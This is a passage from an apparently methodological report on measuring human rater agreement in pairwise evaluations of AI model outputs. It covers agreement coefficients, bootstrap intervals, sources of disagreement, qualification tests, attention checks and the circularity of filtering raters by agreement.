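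| Study | Material | Possible answers | Agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Responses to dementia patients | Either model, or a tie | Not given | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, ordinal alpha 0.59 |
| Nedungadi and colleagues | Pictures drawn by code | Either picture, both valid, neither valid | 70.6% | Alpha 0.60 |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Answers to coding problems | Either answer, or a tie | 94% | Kappa 0.80 |

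The two alphas of about 0.6 aren't interchangeable. Nedungadi and colleagues' raters had four possible answers, and their figures imply that random pairs of votes would agree only about 26% of the time, so 70.6% agreement gave an alpha of 0.60. With two equally common answers, the same agreement would give 0.41. The study's 350 pairs also included 15 checks with a blank picture. If the raters agreed on all of those, they agreed on 69.3% of the real comparisons.

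The highest values in the table come from easy items. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues asked six graduate students to choose between coding answers from the point of view of a described user. To keep the work manageable, they selected shorter answers and comparisons on which at least two AI judges had agreed. On 24 comparisons with the original prompts, the students reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. On the larger unfiltered set, the AI judges agreed with each other 78% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. The human study left out many of the hard cases, so the difference in kappa doesn't show that people were twice as reliable as the AI judges. Raters who compared captioned images reached 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.85, partly because many of the pairs differed widely in quality.

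In the dementia-care study, agreement depended heavily on which model the raters compared with the study's own. Song and colleagues found a kappa of 0.78 for comparisons with Qwen3.5-9B, the small model they had started from, and 0.43 for comparisons with GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.4 comparison, which was closer, some raters cared more about natural conversation and others about calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task.

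The kappa of 0.78 is impressive for votes labelled by model, because kappa is usually lower when one model wins most of the votes. If the new model had taken 90% of the votes, with no ties, a kappa of 0.78 would require 96% agreement. The raters must have agreed that the new model was generally better, and largely agreed on the cases where it wasn't.

### Comparing two answers instead of grading one

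Some evidence suggests that people are more consistent when they compare outputs than when they grade each one separately. Henkel and Hills (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, using crowdworkers from Prolific and schoolwork-style reading tasks rather than AI outputs.

In the first experiment, about 40 people judged answers to ten reading-comprehension questions. One group saw a single answer to each question and said whether it was correct. The other saw a correct and an incorrect answer side by side and said which was more correct. Alpha was 0.66 for separate grading and 0.80 for comparison, and accuracy rose from 73% to 86%. In the second experiment, about 250 people judged the expressiveness of children reading aloud in 44 recordings. Alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.78.

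These are large improvements, and the second task is fairly close to judging AI outputs because it has no objectively correct answer. In the first experiment, though, the comparison group had more information, because every pair contained one right and one wrong answer and a rater who recognised either could work out the other. But two AI outputs may both be good or both be bad. Henkel and Hills also point out that assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

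Together, alpha and the accuracy figures show that raters tended to make the same mistakes. If each rater had an independent 27% chance of error on every item, and the two labels were equally common, alpha for separate grading would be only (2 × 0.73 − 1)², or about 0.21. It was 0.66, so most raters must have been wrong on the same questions. Henkel and Hills could see those mistakes because they had an answer key. Most comparisons of AI outputs have no key, so shared mistakes would look like good agreement.

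### Confidence intervals

A published coefficient is based on one sample of items and raters, so it needs a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. No simple formula gives the interval for alpha, so researchers usually estimate it by bootstrapping, or resampling their own data.

An analyst can estimate a 95% interval for alpha on the ten-item dataset by resampling the items. Each resample consists of ten items drawn at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items will appear twice or more and others not at all. The three votes on each item stay together because votes on the same item are related. The analyst calculates alpha for each of several thousand resamples, then removes the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values to get the interval.

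This calculation gives an interval from about −0.25 to 0.57 for the votes labelled by model. With only ten items and three votes each, the estimate of 0.17 is therefore compatible both with raters who agree no more often than chance would predict and with raters who agree about as well as those in the studies above.

Larger studies can have the same problem when alpha is near a threshold. *CLARA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for analysing how groups work together, used alpha because not every rater had scored everything. Alpha among the human raters was 0.637, with a 95% interval from 0.452 to 0.760 based on 10,000 bootstrap repetitions. The estimate is just under the 0.667 threshold, but the interval extends well above and below it, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the raters would meet that standard.

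An interval can also be too narrow. Henkel and Hills report a 99% interval of 0.64 to 0.67 for separate grading, which is surprisingly narrow for ten questions. It probably leaves out most of the uncertainty about which questions they chose, and another ten might have given quite a different alpha.

Resampling items doesn't capture uncertainty about the raters. If a study has many raters, the analyst can resample them as well as the items. Nedungadi and colleagues had two raters, so even thousands of extra picture pairs would have shown only how well those two agree.

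## Error, ambiguity and taste as causes of disagreement

A low alpha does not show why raters disagree. Three causes matter most for a win rate. A rater can make an error, such as missing a false statement or not reading the outputs at all. An item can be ambiguous, so raters in effect answer different questions. Raters can also read carefully, understand the prompt the same way and still want different things from an answer.

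### Three causes, one coefficient

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write both good and deliberately flawed answers to everyday questions. For a question about how to deal with stress, it wrote a correct answer about exercise, diet, sleep and relaxation, and a flawed one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of binge-watching, and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A rater who votes for the second answer as serious advice has almost certainly made an error.

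*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the other two causes. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One output described itself, in character, as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for instructions. The prompt is ambiguous because the user might have wanted either.

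Another prompt was the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One model's response was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other's was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. The prompt is clear enough, and which response raters prefer depends mostly on how much they like to read.

A short derivation shows why a coefficient can't separate these cases. Suppose there are many items and no ties, each item gets new raters, and 75% of votes go to the more popular output. This could happen in three ways:

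- Everyone would prefer the same output after a careful reading, but each vote has a 25% chance of being a slip.
- Each rater has a 75% chance of reading the prompt in the way that favours one output.
- 75% of raters like long answers and the rest like short ones.

When 75% of votes go to the longer answer, two raters agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whether error, ambiguity or taste causes the disagreement. Alpha, with votes labelled by position, is 0.25 in all three cases. If one model writes all the longer answers, its 75% win rate is exactly right when the cause is taste, but much too low when the cause is error, because every rater would prefer that model's answers on reflection.

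To tell error, ambiguity and taste apart, researchers need more than the votes on each item. They can, for example, read the outputs closely, record who cast each vote, or ask the same person to vote again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

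### Reading the disputed items

Zhang and colleagues took the first approach. They used MultiPref, which has four votes per item, and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 items in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, they subtracted one response's score from the other's, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The public version leaves out items with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

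An item is "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items diverged. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref items and 15% of all HelpSteer2 items.

Agreement was low in both datasets. Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its distance on the scale. The difference doesn't show that HelpSteer2 had better raters, because the prompts and rating methods also differed. MultiPref used 189 people from Prolific who compared responses directly, while HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people from Scale AI who scored each response separately.

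To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 items with diverging ratings from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 items from each dataset. An item can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
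| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than rater error. The table is strong evidence that not all disagreement is noise, but weaker evidence about how much of it is.

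One reason is the size of the samples. If the percentages come from the 50 newly labelled items, 14% is seven items, and a 95% interval would run from about 7% to 26%. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. With partial credit for overlapping sets of reasons, the labellers' alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref, just above Krippendorff's lower threshold, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, which is below it.

A bigger problem is that the table has no row for careless raters. Its last row covers mistakes in the responses, which only some raters may have noticed. If a rater clicked at random on the necklace item, a researcher reading it later would see one long answer and one short answer, and would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

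Explanations after the fact can easily be wrong. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) describes having an AI model explain people's choices between two chatbots. The explanations sounded confident. Prolific turned them into features such as "cites named sources", then had the conversations scored on those features without revealing the winners. Adding the scores made predictions of people's choices 1.4 percentage points worse. Human researchers may explain choices better than the model did, but once they know that raters disagreed, they too are tempted to give confident explanations.

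### Changing the question and the raters

If some items are inherently ambiguous, raters should disagree about the same ones regardless of the question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students on a graduate computer science course and 720 items from an Anthropic dataset. The students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored single responses from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better of two responses and said how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

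Overall agreement was similar whether students compared responses or scored them separately. Two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time (kappa 0.40) when they compared responses, and 54% of the time (kappa 0.38) when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the preference from separate scores. By contrast, Henkel and Hills found that comparison made raters more consistent, though their raters judged schoolwork, and one of their two tasks had right answers.

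The format did change which items raters severely disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items with severe disagreement in one format also had it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every setting, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

That conclusion seems a little too strong for only two votes per item. Two raters will still agree half the time on an item that divides people evenly, so many divisive items would look clear in one round and disputed in the next. The overlap between rounds was also about twice what chance would give, so disagreement depended at least partly on the item.

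A student's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students' verdicts within one format, though the gap in kappa was wider (0.50 against 0.40). Stable differences in taste between students can't explain why a student's own verdict changed between formats. Some of these changes are probably due to the format itself, since two responses can each deserve a 4 and still differ when seen side by side.

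Dsouza and Kovatchev also raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64 by dropping the most disputed items, about 13% of the total. Kappa would rise whatever caused the disagreements, because dropping these items removes the disagreements themselves.

Better raters might disagree less. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four undergraduates who were keen on language research, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, by their thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

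The raters still agreed very little. Across four pairs of models and five qualities, Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. The lowest and highest values were both for reasoning, but on different pairs of models, which suggests that the individual values are quite noisy. Agreement was low even when raters compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o, where no kappa exceeded about 0.20.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation here, though the study doesn't show that the students had firm, differing tastes. They may have been choosing almost arbitrarily between answers of similar quality. Zhao, Rush and Goyal conclude that an organiser who sees low agreement on open-ended questions can't tell whether the raters were lazy or the questions were subjective.

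### HUMAINE and the 66% ceiling

HUMAINE is Prolific's continuing study of how people judge AI models. It included Petrova and colleagues' paper on 28 models, and by June 2026 it covered 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes that picked a winner. Prolific reports that people's choices are hard to predict, but it also sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that software can't replace them.

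Prolific tried to predict each choice from the conversation, using features such as length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an AI model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having an AI judge read both conversations and pick the likely winner changed accuracy by only about a percentage point, even when the judge could see the rater's earlier reasoning. Choices were easy to predict when one model was clearly better and hard when the two were close.

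Petrova and colleagues had only one person judge each conversation, so this 66% does not measure how often two people would agree, and nobody can calculate that from their data.

The ceiling implies a minimum level of agreement if a second person reads the same conversation and votes independently, with the same chance as the first of preferring each model, and if the predictor knows nothing about the individual rater. Under these assumptions, if the predictor is right 66% of the time, the two raters would agree at least 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). They could agree 100% of the time if everyone responded to the same quality and the predictor couldn't detect it. The 66% is therefore compatible with almost any level of agreement above chance.

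Prolific also found that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance in people's five ratings. The match with 66% is probably a coincidence, though Prolific suggests it probably isn't. Random guessing between two models gives 50% accuracy but explains none of the variance, so there is no reason for the two percentages to be equal.

Two other HUMAINE findings seem to conflict. According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. The more detailed figures cover how much people write in their comments and whether they decide on one quality or several, both of which were nearly unrelated to demographics. Yet Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55,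 and in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model M to model N, and the groups are the same size. Age then explains 0.02²/0.25, or 0.16%, of the variance in individual votes, and knowing someone's age raises the accuracy of a guess about their vote from 50% to 52%. But the groups favor different models, and with 10,000 votes per group, neither result is likely to be due to chance. Where many models are nearly tied, differences this small can move a model several places in the ranking.

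Some of the movement is presumably still due to chance. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per demographic group, so each model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them on average. Their statistical model pulls the groups' scores towards the overall average to allow for this, but it can't remove the uncertainty.

People also differ in how readily they pick a winner. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie on the overall verdict 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those over 55. On core task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%. Prolific could predict ties somewhat better when it used a rater's history. It argues that people mostly agree on which model is better when they pick one, but differ in whether they do.

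HUMAINE has no shared items, so it can't test the first half of that claim, but two smaller studies that have them support it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and their alpha was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other outright only 10% of the time. Most disagreements in MT-Bench and MultiPref were also between a tie and a preference.

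### Asking the same person twice

Prolific doesn't know whether the unpredictable third of choices reflects real preferences or people's inconsistency. When it published its report, it planned to run a test–retest study, in which the same people would judge the same comparisons twice, but had not yet done so.

The table uses the earlier example, with a 75% share of votes, to show what a retest can and can't reveal. It assumes that raters don't remember their first vote.

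| Why 25% of votes go to the less popular output | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own vote |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote has a 25% chance of being a slip | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Raters settle on a reading of the prompt afresh each time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A quarter of raters always read the prompt the other way | 62.5% | 100% |
| A quarter of raters have the opposite taste | 62.5% | 100% |
| A quarter of raters hold the same false belief | 62.5% | 100% |

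Having raters compare the same outputs a second time shows which disagreements are stable, but not whether a stable disagreement comes from taste or from a persistent mistake. A rater who believes a false statement will reward it both times.

There is still little evidence on preference votes. The SciArena experts repeated nearly all of their own votes, so much of their disagreement with each other was probably stable. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less consistent. Even when they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in only 73.9% of cases (34 of 46). In some of the other 12 cases, they may have switched to "about the same" without reversing their choice. There is no agreement rate between raters to compare this with, because each participant judged answers to their own past questions, and those answers were written with or without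 the participant's personal details.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified raters comparing complex, high-quality answers often had inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Xu and Jurgens, found that annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time on four other language tasks.

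In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some votes don't express a preference. They looked for people in an existing dataset who had scored the same exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The team examined 44 cases in which a repeated score changed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as having no real opinion behind them, and 32% as opinions formed on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind.

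These percentages describe only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Still, raters forced to choose between two equally good greetings may have no preference, in which case their disagreement reflects neither error nor a difference in taste.

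### Agreement without validity, and validity without agreement

Raters can also agree because they share a weakness. In Wu and Aji's experiment, 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons among 12 kinds of answer. Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate how often one player will beat another. Answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors were rated 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words were rated 970. At those ratings, the crowd would choose the longer, wrong answer about 58% of the time.

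Twenty experts judged 200 of the comparisons and ranked those two kinds of answer in the opposite order, with scores of 892 and 1029. Kappa between the crowd and the experts was only 0.08. Wu and Aji's figures don't show how well crowdworkers agreed with each other, but a shared preference for longer answers would have raised their agreement.

In Prolific's HUMAINE, by contrast, longer answers were slightly less likely to win. Wu and Aji's short answers were only 50 words long, so raters may have found them skimpy, whereas many recent models write far more than people want. But Prolific did find that raters slightly favored flattery. After controlling for each model's overall strength, it found that a noticeably more flattering response (by one standard deviation) would win about 53% of otherwise even contests. If most raters like flattery a little, it will tend to increase their agreement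 while making the win rate a worse measure of usefulness.

Training raters in a shared convention can also produce agreement. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had pairs of researchers score the same chatbot replies for appropriateness, information and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs discussed their differences and rescored the items until their average kappa passed 0.7. Agreement between these pairs stayed lower than agreement within them, because each pair had settled the awkward cases in its own way. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, which the researchers seem to have understood in much the same way from the start.

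Lee and colleagues also point to SummEval, a dataset of judgements about summaries. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other reasonably well and its experts did so well, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. At least one group must have been measuring something other than what the organisers wanted, which could not have been detected from either group's agreement coefficient alone.

A win rate can be correct even when agreement is low. Suppose half of a model's users want the 53-word answer about necklaces and half want the 356-word one. If raters represent the users and report their preferences honestly, two raters will agree about half the time, alpha will be about 0, and the win rate will correctly be 50%. Low agreement does make it impossible to say which answer is better for everyone, but a win rate doesn't require one answer to be better for everyone.

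### The case for removing errors

Still, not every dissenting vote deserves respect. A rater who votes for the coffee-and-Floga answer because they didn't read it isn't expressing a minority taste, and counting that vote doesn't make an evaluation more inclusive.

Errors may not cancel out. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who scored similar prompts inconsistently also rated them as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, the team hasn't shown that the filtered verdicts lead to better models, and an inconsistent rater might still be right that a prompt is fairly harmless.

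*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in almost the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues. Its method estimates a true label for each item and a reliability score for each rater, then adjusts how strongly each item influences a model's training. The paper reports more robust models as a result. (HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so there the method relies on the order in which an item's votes are listed, which is a fairly crude substitute.)

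This approach makes sense if most items have a better answer that careful people would recognise. Otherwise it is risky, because a rater who consistently likes short answers in a crowd that likes long ones will look unreliable. Removing raters who often disagree with the others carries the same risk. A retest would protect the rater who prefers short answers, whose votes would be stable, but it would also protect a rater who consistently rewards answers that are confident but wrong.

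Organisers have the strongest grounds for discarding a vote when they can identify a mistake without relying on the other votes, such as a false statement the rater should have caught or an instruction the chosen output plainly ignored. It would be better to rewrite the PostgreSQL prompt so that it has one meaning, while the disagreement about the necklaces needs no correction.

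## Screening raters and checking that they understood the task

Organisers can catch many errors without comparing raters' votes. They decide who may take part, test applicants, check raters during the work, and sometimes discard votes at the end. These measures work fairly well against people who guess or can't follow the outputs, but do much less to reduce disagreement between people who understand the task and want different things from an answer.

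### Eligibility filters and qualification tests

Platforms such as Prolific let organisers filter raters by country, language, education and approval rate (the share of a rater's earlier work that clients accepted). In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had raters compare answers based on search results. They admitted only raters whose main language was English, who lived in a country where English is an official language, and who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%.

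A language filter keeps out people who would struggle to read the outputs. A high approval rate does little to guarantee that a worker is careful. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and most of them dropped out or failed when given further tests.

| Stage | People left |
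|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Also made at most one mistake in the test | 26 |
| Started a trial task of about an hour | 19 |
| Finished the trial task | 12 |
| Finished the main task within a week | 8 |

In the qualification test, people read definitions and examples, then judged summaries of three documents on six yes/no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the document. They then scored 40 more summaries in a trial task, which showed who could sustain the work. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 people who completed it.

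The main task was to score how much of one summary's content appeared in another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 among the final eight raters and 0.080 among 276 others who did the same task and met the eligibility rules but hadn't taken the tests. Keeping out bad raters doesn't explain all of the difference, because the eight had also had instruction and an hour's practice, whereas the 276 completed only about two batches each.

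It is also unclear whether the eight raters were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated at 0.03 with experts' scores, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so they might have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. The screening produced high agreement, but Zhang, Mille and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't guarantee correct answers.

A qualification test is only useful if people can't easily pass it by luck. Someone who guesses on two yes/no questions gets both right a quarter of the time. If the test has ten such questions and allows one mistake, a guesser passes about 1% of the time, because only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers have at most one mistake.

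| Pass mark, with two possible answers per question | Passes by guessing | Passes if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 25% | 81% |
| All 4 of 4 | 6% | 66% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1% | 74% |
| At least 17 of 18 | 0.007% | 45% |

A pass mark of nine out of ten is better than four out of four because it stops more guessers and lets through more competent people. The last row corresponds to the test in *A Needle in a Haystack*, which had 18 yes/no answers. More than half of people who were right 90% of the time would fail it. An answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' own judgement, so some of the 112 people who passed the attention check and then failed the test may have been capable.

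*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used the nine-out-of-ten rule. Fifty people on Prolific, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, judged ten pairs of outputs in which the better one was easy to see. Sixteen became raters. If all 50 had guessed, fewer than one would have passed on average, so the 16 could clearly tell a good output from a bad one.

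Four of these 16 people then voted on each of 1,752 items. A rater agreed with the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, almost the same as the 66% that Dubois and colleagues found among crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. This doesn't show that the screening test was useless, because the items were different and Lyu and colleagues allowed ties. But even after screening, agreement varied considerably with the kind of question, from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on reasoning about numbers. The test was made of pairs with a clear winner, so it couldn't show how raters would vote on close ones.

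One comparison seems to show that screening lowers agreement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank outputs for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It chose people who wrote good responses to sensitive prompts and who flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs much as its researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors took no screening test and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The published margins are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. If these are standard errors, the gap is more than twice its own standard error and probably isn't due to chance.

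This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening, because OpenAI didn't assign people to the two groups at random and the groups may have judged different outputs. They may also have applied different standards. The screened group produced the training data, for which OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI also screened mainly for people who would notice harmful content, which could lower agreement when one rater notices a subtle problem that both might otherwise have missed.

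The two groups did agree on the main result. Both strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was based on.

### Comprehension checks and training

A rater can read both outputs carefully and still judge them by the wrong standard. If the instructions put truthfulness above helpfulness, a rater who missed that rule might choose an answer that looks useful but contains a false statement. A comprehension check should catch this. For example, the organisers could show raters a polished false answer next to a plain true one and ask which is better according to the instructions.

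*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, took its comprehension questions from an earlier round of the same work. Crowdworkers had to match quotations about COVID-19 vaccination to themes. The team picked four quotations on which people had agreed strongly before. In one, which matched the theme "Support Incentives", a parent said that a $100 payment for getting vaccinated had been useful just before the school year.

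Choosing questions this way makes the team unlikely to reject people over an arguable answer. However, such questions are easy. They will catch someone who has misunderstood the themes altogether, but probably not someone who draws the line between two similar themes in the wrong place.

Training can correct misunderstandings as well as detect them. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in NVIDIA's series of datasets, about 200 raters took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Much shorter training is common, but there is some evidence that it achieves little.

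Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people to say whether a person or GPT-3 had written a story, a news article or a recipe. This isn't a preference task, but it has right answers, so the team could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, exactly as often as if they had guessed. The team then tried three kinds of training on new participants:

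- Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%.
- Three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation, raised it to 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human text and one machine text, raised it to 53%.

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, but not within any one type of text. Alpha never exceeded 0.11, and the groups with higher agreement weren't more accurate.

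Feedback on three practice texts did shift people's attention in a sensible direction, from form toward content, but it didn't make them good at the task. Before training, about 25% of the reasons in a sample of comments concerned the content of the text, and 47% concerned its form, such as spelling and style. After training, 50% concerned content and 33% form. Longer training might work better, and judging which of two answers is more useful may be easier to teach than spotting GPT-3's writing.

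### Checks during the work

An attention check catches people who aren't reading at all. *A Needle in a Haystack* used a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 31% of people failed to follow it. Excluding them raised average alpha in the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41. The check identified these people without considering whether they agreed with anyone, so the increase is good evidence that their answers were adding noise.

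A rater may notice a highlighted instruction and still skim everything else. Organisers can therefore mix in items that have a known answer but look like all the others, so that raters have to judge the outputs to get them right. Spreading these items through the session also catches raters who start carefully but lose interest later.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used two such items, which they call attention checks. They recruited 310 people on Prolific to choose the more persuasive of two AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten real pairs and two pairs in which the team had deliberately spoiled one argument. Anyone who got both spoiled pairs right earned an extra dollar. Of the 310 recruits, 292 passed both checks, and 288 remained after the team removed duplicate participants.

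Those 288 agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

Raters who passed the checks by guessing can't explain this. Suppose everyone who read the arguments passed both checks, and all 18 people who failed were guessing. Guessers fail at least one check 75% of the time, so there would have been about 24 guessers, about six of whom passed. Removing those six would raise agreement by only about 0.3 percentage points.

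Both checks were far easier than the actual task. People who skimmed may be a bigger problem, since a spoiled argument can look bad at a glance and they could have passed the checks. But careful readers could easily have disagreed too, because the arguments all came from the same system and supported the same policy. Agreement was no higher on the pairs that an AI judge had rated furthest apart (58.3%) than on those it had rated closest (58.4%).

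Minimum reading times catch raters who click through too fast to have read anything. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire completed in less than ten minutes. Each questionnaire contained 15 pairs, so ten minutes allows 20 seconds per answer. The team estimated that a fast reader gets through 120 words in that time, but the answers averaged about 250 words. A fast reader could therefore pass after reading only about half of each answer.

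Raters took an average of 25 minutes to complete a questionnaire of about 7,500 words. They answered 105 questions, because they judged each pair of answers in seven respects. Even if they had spent no time on the questions, they would have had to read 300 words a minute, so the average rater probably skimmed at least some of the answers.

A stricter limit may not help. Zhang, Mille and colleagues applied one to their 276 unscreened people, keeping only those who had taken long enough to read the texts and had finished at least three batches. This left 25 people, and alpha hardly changed. A long working time may only mean that someone left the page open.

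Written explanations are more informative, because they can show that a rater misread an output or applied the wrong standard. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 people, or 18.6% of participants, because their explanations were copied from the task, were vague, or contradicted their own answers. Reading explanations takes time, and careful raters who are bad at explaining their choices may be rejected.

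### Removing raters who disagree

Once the votes are in, organisers can look for raters who seldom agree with the others, to find careless people whom the earlier checks missed. This method is partly circular, because removing those raters raises agreement whatever caused them to disagree.

Suppose two people both guess on ten items with two possible answers. They will agree on at least seven of them about 17% of the time:

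$$\frac{120+45+10+1}{1024}=17.2\%$$

Ten guessers form 45 pairs, and about eight of those pairs would reach 70% agreement or more. An organiser who kept only the people in those pairs would seem to have found reasonably consistent raters, but they would agree half the time on new items.

Selecting votes within each item can inflate measured agreement even more. If five people choose between two outputs by tossing coins, at least three will always choose the same one. Keeping only the three votes that agree most would therefore produce perfect agreement from random votes.

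*HelpSteer2* (2024) used a milder version of this procedure. NVIDIA collected up to five sets of scores per response and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed the work of raters it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Cohen's kappa for helpfulness, weighted by the square of the distance between scores, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Because the scores had five levels, this selection wouldn't produce perfect agreement from random answers, but it would still raise kappa. It is impossible to tell from these two figures how much of the increase came from better raters.

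The 0.706 isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.389 in *Diverging Preferences*. That kappa includes the disputed items missing from the public dataset, and it measures agreement on preferences inferred from the scores rather than on the scores themselves.

Gienapp and colleagues had the same problem with their comparisons. Average alpha over the seven questions was initially 0.19. The team then used the statistical method MACE, which estimates each rater's competence largely from how well their answers fit everyone else's. Removing roughly the least competent quarter of raters increased alpha to 0.41. The team also removed about a fifth of the pairs, those on which most questions had no majority answer, and alpha rose to 0.48.

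Some of this improvement is probably real. Three members of the team judged 30 of the excluded pairs and had an alpha of only 0.03, which supports the team's view that the outputs in those pairs were nearly impossible to separate. But both steps used agreement to decide what to keep, and the team then calculated alpha from the votes it kept, so 0.48 is not a fair estimate of how well the remaining raters would agree on new items.

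The obvious remedy is to choose raters on some items and measure their agreement on others. The alpha of 0.534 in *A Needle in a Haystack* was measured this way, since the team chose its raters before the main task began, and so was the 67.0% in HREF. When the *Needle* team instead used MACE to filter unscreened raters by their votes on the main task, alpha rose as high as 0.754, but only 7.6% of the raters and 18 of the 30 batches remained, with an average of 1.2 raters per batch.

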